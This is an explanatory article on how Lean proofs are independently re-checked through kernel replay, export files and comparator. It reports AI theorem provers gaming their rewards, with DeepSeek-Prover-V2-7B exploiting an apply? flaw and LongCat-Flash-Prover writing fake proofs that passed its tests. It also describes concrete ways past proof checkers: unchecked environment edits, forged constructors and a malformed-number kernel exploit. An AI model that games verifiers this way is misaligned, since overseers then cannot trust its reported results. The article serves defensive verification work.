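# Independent re-checking of exported Lean proofs with external type checkers

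## How Lean accepts a proof, and why a proof is checked twice

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. People use it to write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and Lean checks that each proof is complete and correct. Leonardo de Moura launched the project at Microsoft Research in 2013, and version 0.1 came out in June 2014, according to the Lean reference manual. The non-profit Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) has developed it since 2023. Volunteers have built Mathlib, a mathematical library for Lean that holds more than 270,000 theorems by the Lean FRO's count. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also use Lean, partly to prove that software does what it should.

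Lean uses only its kernel, a small part of the system, to decide whether to accept a proof. Bugs elsewhere can't make Lean accept an invalid proof, provided that the proof went through the kernel and the kernel is correct. Either condition can fail, so Lean's developers and users have built ways to check a finished proof again, using the same kernel or one written by someone else.

### From source text to an accepted theorem

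These two lines of Lean are adapted from an example by de Moura, in *Lean*, a set of slides from 2026:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The `def` line defines a natural number n to be odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1. The `theorem` line states that 3 is odd and proves it. It has the same form as a constant declaration in an ordinary program, with a name, a type after the colon and a value after the `:=`, because in Lean a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a value of that type. Logicians call this idea propositions as types. A value of type `odd 3` is a pair consisting of a number k and a proof that 3 = 2k + 1. The number 1 works. De Moura's slide has a 2 there instead, as an example of a mistake, and Lean rejects it because 2 · 2 + 1 is 5 and nobody can prove that 3 = 5. Checking a proof is therefore type-checking,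 the same kind of test that stops a programmer in another language from dividing a number by a word.

Lean works through a file one command at a time. According to Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*, a parser first turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator then translates what the user wrote into Lean's core type theory, a much smaller language that leaves nothing implicit. In the example, the elaborator must work out that k is a natural number, that the angle brackets build a proof of an "exists" statement, and which kind of multiplication the asterisk stands for.

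The words `by decide` call a tactic, a program that builds part of a proof. This one evaluates whether 3 = 2 · 1 + 1 and supplies the missing part of the proof. Longer proofs consist mostly of tactics, which de Moura compares to moves in a game. The user looks at the remaining goals, applies a tactic, and repeats this until none are left. To prove that the square of an odd number is odd, the user unpacks the assumption n = 2k + 1, simplifies, gives 2k² + 2k as the new witness, and leaves the remaining arithmetic to the `lia` tactic.

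A chain of tactics of any length produces one explicit term, and the kernel checks only that term. It infers the term's type and compares it with the type that states the theorem. The two types may be written differently. In the example, the term has the type "there is a k with 3 = 2k + 1", whereas the theorem is stated as `odd 3`, so the kernel has to unfold the definition of `odd` before the two match. Types that match after this kind of computation are definitionally equal. The elaborator also has a type checker, which is essentially independent of the kernel's, as Carneiro pointed out in Srinivas and Carneiro (2024), but Lean relies on the kernel's check to accept a proof.

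The kernel does not search for proofs, fill in blanks, or test whether recursive functions terminate. It needs no termination test because of how Lean treats inductive types, which an author defines by listing their constructors, the ways of building a value. The natural numbers have two constructors, zero and "the successor of". `False`, the contradictory proposition, is an inductive type with no constructors, so no one should be able to build a value of it. For every inductive type, the kernel generates a recursor, the principle of induction and recursion for that type. The elaborator rewrites ordinary recursive definitions in terms of recursors. Every function built that way terminates, so a successful translation proves that the function terminates.

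Lean's kernel checks one declaration at a time, such as a definition, a theorem, an axiom or an inductive type. Once the kernel accepts a declaration, Lean adds it to the environment, the collection of everything accepted so far, and later commands can use it by name. At the end of a module, usually one source file, Lean writes the module's additions to the environment into a binary .olean file. The data in this file have the same layout as in memory, so later runs can load them without translation, which makes imports fast. Lean does not put stored declarations through the kernel again on import, so anyone who imports Mathlib takes a very large number of them as already checked.

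### Axioms, sorry and metaprograms

An axiom is a declaration that has a type but no value. It postulates that something of that type exists, and the kernel can check only that the type itself makes sense. The *Axioms* chapter of the Lean manual declares an axiom of type `False` and proves 2 = 5 from it in one more line. The kernel is right to accept that proof, because 2 = 5 does follow from the axiom. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. One makes equivalent propositions equal, one is a form of the axiom of choice, and one governs quotients, the types formed by treating related elements as the same.

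Users write `sorry` in place of a proof they have not yet written. Lean fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which yields a value of any type, so that they can keep working on the rest of the file. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those it depends on through other theorems. If `sorryAx` is on the list, some part of the proof is missing.

Tactics are themselves Lean programs, and any user can write new ones. They belong to a wider class called metaprograms, which run while Lean is processing a file and can build terms and change the environment. A faulty tactic is normally harmless because it can only propose a term as the proof of a theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book for people who want to write their own checkers, gives the example of Aesop, a library that searches for proofs. Its developers wanted a data type that the kernel's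 rules forbid, so they marked it `unsafe`, a label for code that Lean will run but not allow in a proof. Users can still rely on the proofs Aesop finds because the kernel checks each finished proof, regardless of how Aesop found it.

But a metaprogram runs inside the same process as the kernel, and besides proposing terms it can read and write files. The regular ways of adding to the environment all go through the kernel, yet Lean's developers acknowledge that a metaprogram can, with some effort, add a value that the kernel never checked. *Metamath Zero* (2019), a paper on a different proof system, raises a related worry about kernels in general. If the program around a kernel is written in C++, a memory error anywhere in that program can corrupt the whole run, including the kernel, so the correctness of even a small kernel depends on code that isn't counted as part of it. The paper's remedy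 is to run the checker as a separate process, which the operating system isolates from the rest of the program.

### What remains open after Lean says yes

When Lean accepts a theorem, two blue check marks appear beside it in the editor. Three questions remain open, and a tool that resolves one may not help with the others.

One question is whether a kernel checked every declaration on which the theorem rests. Someone may have deliberately used a metaprogram to add a declaration without the kernel checking it. This can also happen by accident. The Lean guide to validating proofs mentions possible bugs in how Lean keeps track of the kernel's state, for instance when it processes proofs in parallel or handles imports. To catch such cases, a tool called leanchecker (formerly lean4checker) reads the declarations back from the .olean file and sends them through the kernel again.

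Running the same kernel again does not help if the kernel itself is wrong, since it will make the same mistake twice. Nobody reported a soundness bug (an error that lets a false theorem through) in the kernel during Lean 3's whole release history, and Mario Carneiro had shown that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory, with some added axioms about very large sets, is consistent. Lean 4 was an almost complete rewrite, but the developers kept the old C++ kernel and extended it, mainly for speed, with arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types (types that occur inside another type's parameters) and built-in access to the fields of a structure. These extensions introduced soundness bugs, as *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes, and the older consistency proof no longer applies directly. Carneiro also doubts that ordinary testing is enough, because soundness bugs are rare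 and tend to be in places the developer never thought to test.

Checking a proof also leaves open whether the statement means what its reader thinks it means. Suppose someone changes the definition in the example above to n = 2k but keeps the name `odd`. Lean will then accept a proof that 4 is odd, and so will every other correct kernel, because the statement is true under that definition. People usually read only the source text, with its notation and abbreviations, and trust the elaborator to have translated it as they would expect. A careful user could instead read the core term that the kernel received, but Böving said on Lean's discussion forum that people generally do not (Böving and Nowak, 2025).

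### A kernel that others can rewrite

The case for a second, separately written kernel goes back to Nicolaas de Bruijn, whose Automath system of 1968 pioneered the checking of proofs by computer. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk ask why anyone should trust a program to check proofs when many programs are faulty. They answer that checking a proof is far simpler than finding one. No program can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, but a program can decide whether a fully written-out text is a proof of it by comparing each step with a short list of rules. The checker can stay small enough for a mathematician to read through, even though the proof may take up megabytes. Anyone who still has doubts can run the proof through a checker of their own. A system that allows this satisfies the de Bruijn criterion.

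The de Bruijn criterion requires the system to keep the whole proof. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, contrasts this with the other classic design, the LCF architecture, named after a prover of the early 1970s. In that design, only a small set of trusted functions can create a theorem, so the system can discard the proof steps after carrying them out. This saves space but leaves nothing for a second checker to read. Neither design is safe by construction. According to *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course text, some code must still be trusted, and the engineer's task is to make that code small enough to inspect.

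Lean follows de Bruijn's principle in that its proofs are terms, which it can write out to a file for another program to check. The project intended this from early on. *The Making of Lean* (de Moura, 2025) lists among Lean's design principles a minimal kernel for which other people can easily write independent type checkers, and the slides for de Moura's *Lean in Lean* include "de Bruijn's principle" among the goals. *Type Checking in Lean 4* estimates, though, that writing a checker takes more than an afternoon but is within reach of a determined amateur. Lean 4's extensions gave developers more to implement, and the rewrite left the Lean 3 checkers unusable, so developers had to start again. There are now independent kernels in Rust and in Lean itself.

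Someone who checks a proof with a second kernel still has to trust Lean's logic, the author of the new checker, and the compiler and number library it relies on. *Type Checking in Lean 4* represents the checkers as overlapping circles, one for each checker. Someone who runs several of them has to trust only that no soundness bug lies where all the circles overlap. The size of that region depends on how differently the developers approached their checkers.

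### Proofs that nobody reads

For a long time the second check was a refinement. A person had usually written the proof and understood the idea behind it, so a kernel bug could do damage only if it coincided with a human error. That human understanding is now largely missing. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026 is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. The project behind *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) has a policy that no human reviews any proof, so trust rests on the kernel and the statement.

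Under the de Bruijn criterion, the search for a proof can in principle be arbitrarily complex and unreliable, as long as a small kernel accepts the resulting term. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare Lean to cryptography, where a verifier checks a certificate without trusting whoever made it.

Developers also train AI systems by rewarding them when Lean accepts their proofs. This can teach a model to get invalid proofs accepted as well as to find valid ones. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites a case that Ren and colleagues reported in 2025, in which the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B learned to exploit a flaw in Lean 4.9.0 involving `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a fitting lemma.

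*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a broader failure. The developers rewarded their model when Lean accepted its file and the target theorem still had the right definition, but they let the model edit everything around the theorem. The model became good at writing fake proofs that passed both tests. The team then wrote a parser to detect the cheating patterns, went back to step 80 and resumed training, and the cheating subsided. A better kernel would not have prevented the cheating, because the flaw was in the test built around Lean's check.

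The Lean guide now classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, along with code written to deceive. For proofs in this category, it recommends comparator, a tool that builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it, re-checks it outside the sandbox and compares its statement with a trusted copy.

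## Replaying a compiled module through Lean's own kernel

The simplest second check, which Lean's developers call replay, is to send the declarations Lean has stored through its kernel again. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, released a program for this, lean4checker, in September 2023. Lean has included the program under the name leanchecker since version 4.28.0 (February 2026), though Lean's guide to validating proofs still uses the old name.

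### A theorem that never reached the kernel

Limperg (2023), in *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, a thread on Lean's discussion forum, showed how easily a false theorem can bypass the kernel. In Lean 4 the environment is an ordinary value in the programming language, and it contains a table that maps each name to its declaration. A metaprogram can copy the table, add an entry and tell Lean to use the copy. Limperg's metaprogram added a theorem that stated `False`, with a meaningless proof term because the entry needed one. The metaprogram never sent the entry to the kernel, and Lean reported no error.

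The file then used the new theorem to prove `False`. The kernel checked this second proof and, under its rules, correctly accepted it, because the table listed a theorem of exactly the required type. The build finished without errors. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician working towards a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, ran `#print axioms` on the result and got an empty list, because the command collects only axioms and the fake entry was labelled as a theorem. Buzzard wondered what would happen if someone accused him of cheating this way.

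Carneiro had known about the trick for some time and thought it was a consequence of Lean 4's design. In Lean 3, by contrast, the environment was a C++ object that users could change only through a fixed set of functions. He did not count the trick as a soundness bug, since the kernel never gave a wrong answer. He also thought nobody would do this by accident, because it takes a low-level function that people don't use in practice. Eric Wieser was less sure, because some commands generate declarations automatically, and a badly written one might add them without sending them to the kernel.

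Others in the thread wanted Lean to block this kind of access altogether. Sebastian Ullrich, a Lean developer, instead suggested a small separate program that would load the compiled files and send every declaration to the kernel without running any metaprograms. Morrison had a prototype the next day and released it two days after that.

### The replay procedure

In this example, a module contains only the definition of `odd` and the theorem `three_is_odd` from the previous section, and Lean has already compiled it to an .olean file. leanchecker starts as a new process and loads the compiled files of the module's imports to form a starting environment. It then reads the module's own .olean file and collects its constants. A constant is any named entry in the environment, including constructors and recursors as well as definitions and theorems. The tactic `by decide` does not run again, because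 the file contains the finished term that it produced. According to Carneiro, who looked into this, loading the files does not let custom code run and interfere with the checker.

A library function called `replay` then processes the module's constants, skipping those marked `unsafe` or `partial`, which belong to running code and not to proofs. According to Lean's documentation, the function keeps a set of names it still has to process, and before replaying a constant from that set, it replays every constant that one refers to. If it starts with `three_is_odd`, it finds a reference to `odd` and replays `odd` first. Both declarations also mention the natural numbers, but these came with the imports and are already in the environment.

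Once the dependencies are in place, the function rebuilds the declaration from the stored constant and passes it to the kernel, which runs the check it should have run during the build. If the kernel accepts the declaration, the function adds it to the new environment and continues; otherwise, the function stops with an error.

Limperg's theorem fails at this point because it gives the proposition `False` itself where a proof of `False` belongs. Morrison's prototype printed the kernel's error that the term had type `Prop`, the type of all propositions, instead of the expected type `False`. The prototype also caught a second trick from the same day, a theorem that used itself as its proof. When the kernel checks such a proof, the theorem isn't in the new environment yet, so the kernel reports an unknown constant.

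The kernel generates an inductive type's constructor and recursor entries itself, so replay can't submit them one by one. Instead it submits the inductive type and lets the kernel generate new entries. At the end it compares these with the stored entries and raises an error if they are not identical.

The first release of lean4checker dropped the stored constructors and recursors. Within hours, Henrik Böving, who later worked on comparator, asked whether someone could insert a fake one, and it turned out to be possible. Suppose module A contains a forged constructor for `False`, a type that has none, and module B imports A. When the checker replayed A, it dropped the forged constructor and would have rejected any theorem in A that relied on it. But when it replayed B, it loaded A's environment as stored, including the forged constructor, and accepted a proof of `False` in B. Morrison added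 the comparison the same day, so the checker now rejects A itself.

Carneiro saw a deeper weakness, which is that replay has to reconstruct the declarations Lean sent to the kernel because the finished environment does not record them. The stored entry for an inductive type has several other fields that Lean assumes are consistent with one another, and someone could also forge any of these. He would have preferred Lean to store the original declarations.

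The replay function is part of Lean itself, so other programs can use it. Its documented purposes are verifying an environment and safely moving constants from one environment to another. Aesop, the proof-search library, uses it to move constants. In Morrison (2024), *Lean.Replay*, Limperg explains that Aesop explores different branches of a proof in separate environments and has to merge them at the end, and that replaying the constants seemed safer than copying them.

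### One module, or everything beneath it

Users start the checker through Lake, Lean's build tool, after building the project. Lean's page for lean4checker lists three forms of the command:

```
lake env leanchecker                          # the project's modules
lake env leanchecker Mathlib.Data.Nat.Basic   # one module
lake env leanchecker --fresh Mathlib          # a module and all it imports
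```

If the second command finishes without an error, the kernel has accepted every declaration that replay submitted from that module, assuming the imported modules are sound. That may be enough for someone who trusts Mathlib but not a proof built on it. An error means either that the kernel rejected a declaration or that a stored constructor or recursor differed from the generated one. The user can't tell from the error whether somebody tampered with the environment or Lean made a mistake in its own bookkeeping.

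The first command makes the same conditional check for each module of the project. Each check starts from the compiled files of the module's imports, so the checks can run in parallel, as they did in the original lean4checker. If every module passes, including all direct and indirect imports, the user doesn't have to take any module on trust. Carneiro favoured this piecemeal approach, provided that the checker compared all the stored entries with what the kernel generates.

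With `--fresh`, the checker starts from an empty environment and also replays the imported constants, including those in Lean's core library. This removes the assumption about the imports in one run, and Lean's guide recommends this form for a theorem of interest. It is slow because the program adds everything to a single environment in a single thread.

*Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) describes a Lean library that proves properties of programs running on the Ethereum blockchain. It reports a piecemeal run over all 1,484 of the library's modules, one at a time. Two modules had to be named by hand because the library's root module does not import them, so a check that followed its imports would have missed them. The run also covered 22 modules of the project's Ethereum specification. Every declaration passed, but the run did not check Mathlib or Lean's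 core library.

The same project paired the replay with a script that traced which axioms its 102,116 constants depend on. Replay confirms only that each declaration is well typed, so it does not rule out extra axioms. The script found only Lean's three standard axioms. The project wrote its own script because `#print axioms` can miss axioms that a theorem depends on through an imported inductive type, a problem it reported to Lean's developers.

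For *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026), a computing cluster ran `--fresh` on all 141 library modules and on the module that imports them, then ran the default mode. The replay used a slightly earlier version than the published one, which drops two claims. The difference is probably harmless here, but a replay checks only the compiled files it reads.

One can also replay only a theorem's dependencies. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) used its own script to collect the 123,010 constants its main theorems depend on, including those from Mathlib, and replayed them from an empty environment. Like `--fresh`, this removes the need to trust imports, but it skips the parts of Mathlib that the theorems never use.

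### What replay costs

When Morrison proposed adding lean4checker to Mathlib's continuous integration, the automatic tests that run on each proposed change, the checker added about six minutes to every run. Lean's guide recommends that any project use it this way, partly to deter simple attacks.

Six minutes is reasonable for checking a finished theorem but long for a service that checks millions of proofs. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a service, run by the company Axiom Math. Its `verify_proof` tool compares a proof with the intended statement and inspects the axioms, but skips replay. On 1,000 requests from real users, it took a median of 0.97 seconds, compared with 10.1 seconds for SafeVerify, a community tool that does replay, and 95.7 seconds for comparator. Replay doesn't account for the whole gap, since both slower tools also reload the imports for every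 request and take other precautions.

Comparator reached a verdict on 938 of the requests and agreed with `verify_proof` on all of them. This is only limited evidence that skipping the replay let nothing through, because both tools rejected 880 of those requests. Comparator could have exposed a tampered environment only among the 58 proofs that `verify_proof` accepted. Xin and colleagues claim only that the risk is low among cooperative users. They note that `verify_proof` would accept a fake theorem of Limperg's kind, and advise anyone who handles hostile code to add a stricter checker.

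### What a clean replay can miss

Replay checks only what is in the compiled file, so it cannot detect that a theorem is missing. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) discussed a DeepSeek model that had learned to exploit a flaw involving `apply?`. Rute argued that lean4checker would not have exposed the false proofs, contrary to what many people had suggested, because the flaw kept the theorem out of the environment altogether. Everything left in the file was valid, so a replay would have passed. An ordinary tactic inside a proof was enough to get around the kernel, which counts against the view that only deliberate metaprogramming can do so. Rute wanted an official tool that would also compare the proof with a reference statement, as comparator now does.

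Replay also can't re-check calculations that never went through the kernel. The tactic `native_decide` compiles a test to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer as an axiom. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) uses it for a computation that runs 100 to 1,000 times faster than it would in the kernel. Replay checks the reasoning around that computation but not its results. In a small experiment for the same paper, Lean accepted a proof of `False` because the compiled code came from an older version of the test's definition. The paper also describes a second proof in which the kernel evaluates everything.

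Replay also does not protect against soundness bugs in the official kernel, and Lean's release notes record fixes for several. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.0* (2026), the release notes for the first version to include leanchecker, lists it under the heading "External Checker". But the tool's own README calls it "not an external verifier", because it uses the Lean kernel. The README describes the tool's purpose as detecting "environment hacking", which Limperg had demonstrated.

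### Untrusted .olean files

Replaying a stranger's proof requires loading an .olean file whose contents the stranger's code may have influenced. Lean does not validate the file when loading it. The operating system maps it directly into memory, and the program follows the pointers in it. Joachim Breitner warned the day after lean4checker's release that a malicious file could contain invalid data or overwrite parts of memory.

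In January 2026, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) demonstrated a milder version of this problem with a four-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hanson's file used unsafe code to create a natural number with a malformed representation in memory, then sent a definition containing it to the kernel by the regular route. The kernel's built-in comparison routines evaluated the number as both no larger than a certain bound and larger than that bound. Any theorem follows from this contradiction, and `#print axioms` listed only one axiom, a standard one.

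lean4checker passed the proof. The .olean file had preserved the malformed number exactly, so the kernel made the same two mistakes again. SafeVerify passed it too. Comparator did not, because it first writes the declarations out as text, in an export file. There the number became an ordinary string of digits, and when comparator read it back the contradiction was gone and the proof no longer type-checked.

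People disagreed about where the fault lay. SafeVerify's developer, GasStationManager, thought a kernel with its own fast arithmetic should be robust against bad numbers. Böving called the numbers a red herring, because the kernel relies in many places on every term having come from Lean's regular constructors. For example, it compares terms using their stored hash codes, which could also be forged. The kernel can't guard every pointer it follows, and in his view the only consistent defence is not to load .olean files from people one doesn't trust.

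Böving's argument is stronger for hostile files. Making the kernel handle invalid numbers safely would block Hanson's proof but leave the other vulnerabilities open. The fix made to SafeVerify within hours has the same limitation. SafeVerify was always meant to reject unsafe definitions, but it checked for them after replay, which had already skipped them. It now checks before replay and catches Hanson's file, but it still loads .olean files.

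A cruder attack is possible earlier, when someone builds the project to get .olean files from its source code, because building runs the project's metaprograms with the user's permissions. Anne Baanen pointed out in Limperg's thread that a Lean file could overwrite lean4checker with a program that approves everything. Morrison found this a little silly, since a C program could also replace the C compiler. Wieser noted that keeping the checker in a read-only file system would prevent the overwriting. Lean's guide nevertheless warns that no further check means anything once a build has compromised the machine.

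Lean's *Comparator* is designed to deal with both problems. Its README describes a general policy of not loading .olean files into its own process. Comparator builds an untrusted proof in a sandbox that restricts access to the computer, and it also uses a sandbox to convert the resulting .olean file to text. It then replays the declarations from the text.

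## The Lean export format

Comparator gets its text from lean4export, the Lean project's official exporter, which loads compiled modules and writes their declarations, and everything they depend on, to an export file. A checker can read this file without using any of Lean's code. *Type Checking in Lean 4* calls exporting the only way to stop trusting the parts of Lean outside the kernel.

A user can export a whole library, or name particular declarations after a double dash:

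```
lake exe lean4export Mathlib > mathlib.ndjson
lake exe lean4export Mathlib -- Nat.add_succ > add_succ.ndjson
```

The second command exports one theorem and its dependencies, so the file is far smaller.

### Three numbered tables

Most entries in an export file add a row to one of three tables, which hold names, universe levels and expressions. Each row has a number that later entries use to refer to it. The remaining entries are declarations, which consist mostly of these references.

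Names in Lean are hierarchical, so `Nat.add_succ` needs a row for `Nat` and another for `add_succ` that refers to the first. According to *Low level format*, the specification of Lean's original export format, number 0 stands for the empty name at the root.

Lean arranges types in a hierarchy of universe levels because a type of all types that belonged to itself would lead to a contradiction. Propositions belong to `Sort 0`, which users write as `Prop`, and ordinary data types such as the natural numbers belong to `Sort 1`. A level can be zero, a named parameter, the successor of another level, the maximum of two levels, or imax(u, v), which is 0 if v is 0 and max(u, v) otherwise. Lean needs imax for "for all" statements, because a claim about all types, however large, is still a proposition and belongs at level 0.

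The expression table holds terms, types and propositions. An expression may be a variable, a sort such as `Prop`, a reference to another declaration, a function, a function applied to one argument, a "for all" type or a local definition. Lean 4 added direct access to a structure's fields, as well as literals for numbers and strings.

In the current format, each entry is a line of JSON. The row number appears under the key `in` for names, `il` for levels and `ie` for expressions. lean4export assigns the numbers in order, but the specification only requires them to be integers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs Lean checkers on a shared collection of export files, tests whether checkers can handle numbers that are skipped or out of order. *Test "sparse-name-index"* skips some numbers, and *Test "level-index-out-of-order"* lists two levels in the wrong order. Five of the 36 programs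 in the site's table of late November 2026 decline both files, including nanoda, a checker written in Rust.

### A small theorem, entry by entry

This theorem states that p holds whenever there is a proof h of p:

```
theorem t (p : Prop) (h : p) : p := h
```

Below is its export in the older text notation, which is more compact than JSON but uses the same three tables. The explanations on the right are not part of the file.

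```
1 #NS 0 t           name t
2 #NS 0 p           name p
3 #NS 0 h           name h
0 #ES 0             Prop
1 #EV 0             variable of the nearest binder
2 #EV 1             variable of the next binder out
3 #EP #BD 3 1 2     ∀ (h : p), p
4 #EP #BD 2 0 3     ∀ (p : Prop) (h : p), p
5 #EL #BD 3 1 1     fun (h : p) => h
6 #EL #BD 2 0 5     fun (p : Prop) (h : p) => h
#DEF 1 4 6          t has type 4 and value 6
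```

The number at the start of a line identifies the row, and the code after it gives the kind of entry. `#NS` adds a string to a name, `#ES` is a sort, `#EV` a variable, `#EP` a "for all" type and `#EL` a function. `#BD` marks an ordinary, explicit argument. The listing groups the rows by table for readability, but a real export mixes names and expressions as needed. The last line starts with `#DEF` because Lean 3's notation used the same command for theorems and definitions. The current format distinguishes them.

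The file identifies variables by numbers, called de Bruijn indices, instead of by names. A binder is the part of an expression that introduces a variable, such as `fun (h : p)`. A variable's index is the number of binders between it and the binder that introduces it. The file includes the names p and h only so that a checker can print the theorem readably.

Row 5 refers to expression 1 twice, with a different meaning each time. The first reference gives the type of h, where only the binder for p is open, so variable 0 is p. The second is the function's body, where the binder for h is also open, so variable 0 is h. In row 3, the body refers to p from inside both binders, so p is variable 1.

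Written out in full, the type and the value have five nodes each, ten in total, but the table needs only seven rows because it stores each repeated part once and refers back to it. This saving is essential in larger proofs. If an expression is paired with itself, then that pair is paired with itself, and so on for 30 rounds, the full expression contains more than a billion copies of the original, while the table grows by only a few rows per round. In *Export format* (Burnham 2021), a forum thread about an exporter for Lean 4, Carneiro warned that exports could grow exponentially without such references.

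### How large the files get

Even with sharing, small theorems produce long files. In the forum thread *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), Hanson gave the example of `Nat.add_succ`, which states that n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. Its proof in the source is a single word, but the export has 572 lines. Most of those lines come from its dependencies, including the definitions of the natural numbers, equality and addition.

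The Arena's table from late November 2026 gives these sizes for whole libraries:

| Export | Size |
|---|---|
| Mathlib | 5.9 GB |
| CSLib, a computer science library | 2.3 GB |
| Std, Lean's standard library | 557.2 MB |
| Init, the core library that Lean files import by default | 331.7 MB |
| Prelude, the first module of Init | 3.6 MB |

The sizes can't be added together because each file also contains what the library imports. Mathlib's export has 112.1 million lines (Lean Kernel Arena, *Test "mathlib"*), or about 53 bytes per line. Init contains 54,475 declarations (Lean Kernel Arena, *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*), averaging about 6 kilobytes each.

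### Information a checker could work out for itself

An inductive type has more parts in the export file than a theorem, which has two expressions. For the natural numbers, the file lists the type, its constructors zero and successor, and its recursor, with a computation rule for each constructor. For zero, the recursor returns the base case; for the successor of n, it applies the step function to n and the result for n.

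The recursor is redundant because a kernel can generate it from the constructors, and Lean 3's format left the checker to do so. In 2021 John Burnham, who was writing a parser for the format, asked whether a Lean 4 version could include the recursors instead. Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda and *Type Checking in Lean 4*, noted that a checker would then need a separate procedure to confirm that the recursors were correct, or it might accept forged ones.

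Bailey proposed additions to the format that would spare checkers a compilation step after parsing. In *Lean 4 export format* (Vajjha, 2025), a developer who had written a parser based on Bailey's book asked why the additions had stalled. They became part of lean4export later that year, and the current format includes them.

Besides the recursor's type and rules, a checker can recompute these fields:

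- the number of fields that each constructor takes
- the list of types that an author declared together in one block
- the K flag, which allows a recursor to compute without first finding a constructor, and which is valid only for certain propositions, such as equalities

A careful checker derives this information itself or compares the file's values with its own. The Arena's collection includes files with false values in these fields to catch checkers that accept them without verifying them.

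Reducibility hints suggest which definitions a checker should unfold first when it compares two expressions. In principle the order doesn't affect the result, so a wrong hint can't make a checker accept a false theorem. But Carneiro advised against treating hints as optional, because a checker that unfolds definitions in a different order from the original proof can take longer than the age of the universe. He expected a library as large as Mathlib to contain enough such cases to matter.

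### What the file leaves out

An export file contains only fully elaborated terms. The source text, with its comments and notation, stays behind, and so do the tactics.

By default, lean4export also omits unsafe declarations and metadata (annotations that tools attach to expressions and that should not affect type checking). WuProver's *lean4export*, a copy of the exporter's repository, documents the options `--export-unsafe` and `--export-mdata`, which include them. Someone testing a checker may want the unsafe declarations as examples of what it should reject.

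An export file is also safer to receive than an .olean file, because it cannot contain executable code or pointers that Lean would follow unchecked. Each reference in it is a number that the checker looks up in a table it has built itself, and the checker can stop with an error if the number is missing from the table.

A malicious export file can still contain an enormous number, nest expressions so deeply that the checker runs out of memory, or exploit a bug in the parser. These risks are common to programs that read untrusted text files, and a programmer can guard against them without knowing Lean's internals.

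### From a text format to JSON

Lean's original exporter was part of Lean, and its text format was meant to be easy to parse. Exported files could import one another, much as source files do. Lean 4 came without an exporter. When Burnham asked about this in September 2021, Carneiro thought writing one would be fairly simple and need no changes to Lean. He also wanted to move to a standard notation such as JSON, since the old format needed a custom parser and was not well protected against strange input.

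Ullrich wrote the new exporter and kept the old format. The repository dates from 1 March 2023, according to ecosyste.ms' *lean4export*. Reservoir's *A simple declaration exporter for Lean 4*, the program's page in Lean's package index, describes the commands added for Lean 4. One writes a string literal as hexadecimal bytes, so that "hi" becomes `68 69`, and a space inside a literal therefore could not cause a parsing error. But the exporter wrote names unchanged, on lines where spaces separated fields, so a space in a name still could.

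This went unnoticed in practice until late 2025, when Mathlib changed how it stores library notes, which are short explanations that several files can refer to. Each note became a declaration with its title as part of the name, such as `LibraryNote.«norm_num lemma function equality»`. A parser that splits this name at the spaces treats `norm_num` as the whole title and cannot parse the remaining three words.

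In *docs for kernel type checking rules for Lean.Expr* (Xue, 2025), a user reported that nanoda had checked 131,241 declarations from Lean's own library without an error but crashed while reading Mathlib's export. Bailey explained that the exporter had written two names incorrectly because they differed only in whitespace, and that one of nanoda's internal checks had detected the error. No version of lean4export could export Mathlib properly at that point.

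There were two ways to fix this. In January 2026 Morrison, who writes on GitHub as kim-em (2026), proposed replacing the spaces in the notes' names with underscores. That would make Mathlib exportable again, but the next project to put a space in a name would have the same problem. The other fix was to change the format to JSON, which puts strings in quotation marks and has rules for special characters inside them, so a parser can always tell where a name ends. The Arena's test files were already in the new format when Breitner described them on 20 January. The format is called NDJSON, for newline-delimited JSON, because each line is a complete JSON object. A checker can therefore process a file of several gigabytes line by line without first loading all of it.

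Carneiro had made the case for JSON more than four years earlier. The delay probably had more to do with a lack of people to do the work than with the design. In March 2025 he described lean4export as not really maintained and suggested that the developers of external checkers maintain it together. Since then, lean4export has kept up with new Lean releases. Reservoir lists 51 versions, including one from October 2026 for the release candidate of Lean 4.36.

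### Trusting the exporter and the parser

*Type Checking in Lean 4* calls the exporter "not a trusted component", which is right as far as the validity of the proofs is concerned. If a bug or deliberate tampering makes lean4export write the wrong proof term for a theorem, a correct checker will reject the term unless it also happens to be a valid proof of the theorem in the file.

The exporter can still write out the wrong theorem. If it exported `t` with the conclusion `True` instead of p, along with a valid proof of that statement, the checker would report no errors. It would also report none if `t` were missing from the file. Someone who looks only at the checker's verdict therefore trusts the exporter to have included the theorem and to have copied its statement and the definitions it uses correctly.

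Bailey's answer is to have the checker print the declarations back in readable form, so that users can compare them with what they meant to export. Users then have to trust the checker's parser and printer instead of the exporter. In Breitner's thread, Snir Broshi, who was thinking of writing a checker, pointed out that a parser could change the meaning of a theorem. For example, a parser that ignored spaces in names could confuse two definitions and check a statement about the wrong one. Writing a parser is also more work than it may seem. Julian Berman, who is developing a checker in Python, said he and a colleague had written and rewritten theirs four times.

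Comparator automates the comparison by running lean4export on both a trusted file containing the intended statement and the untrusted solution. This catches a changed definition that a reader might overlook in a long printout. But both exports come from the same exporter, so a bug that made two different names look alike could hide a difference between the files.

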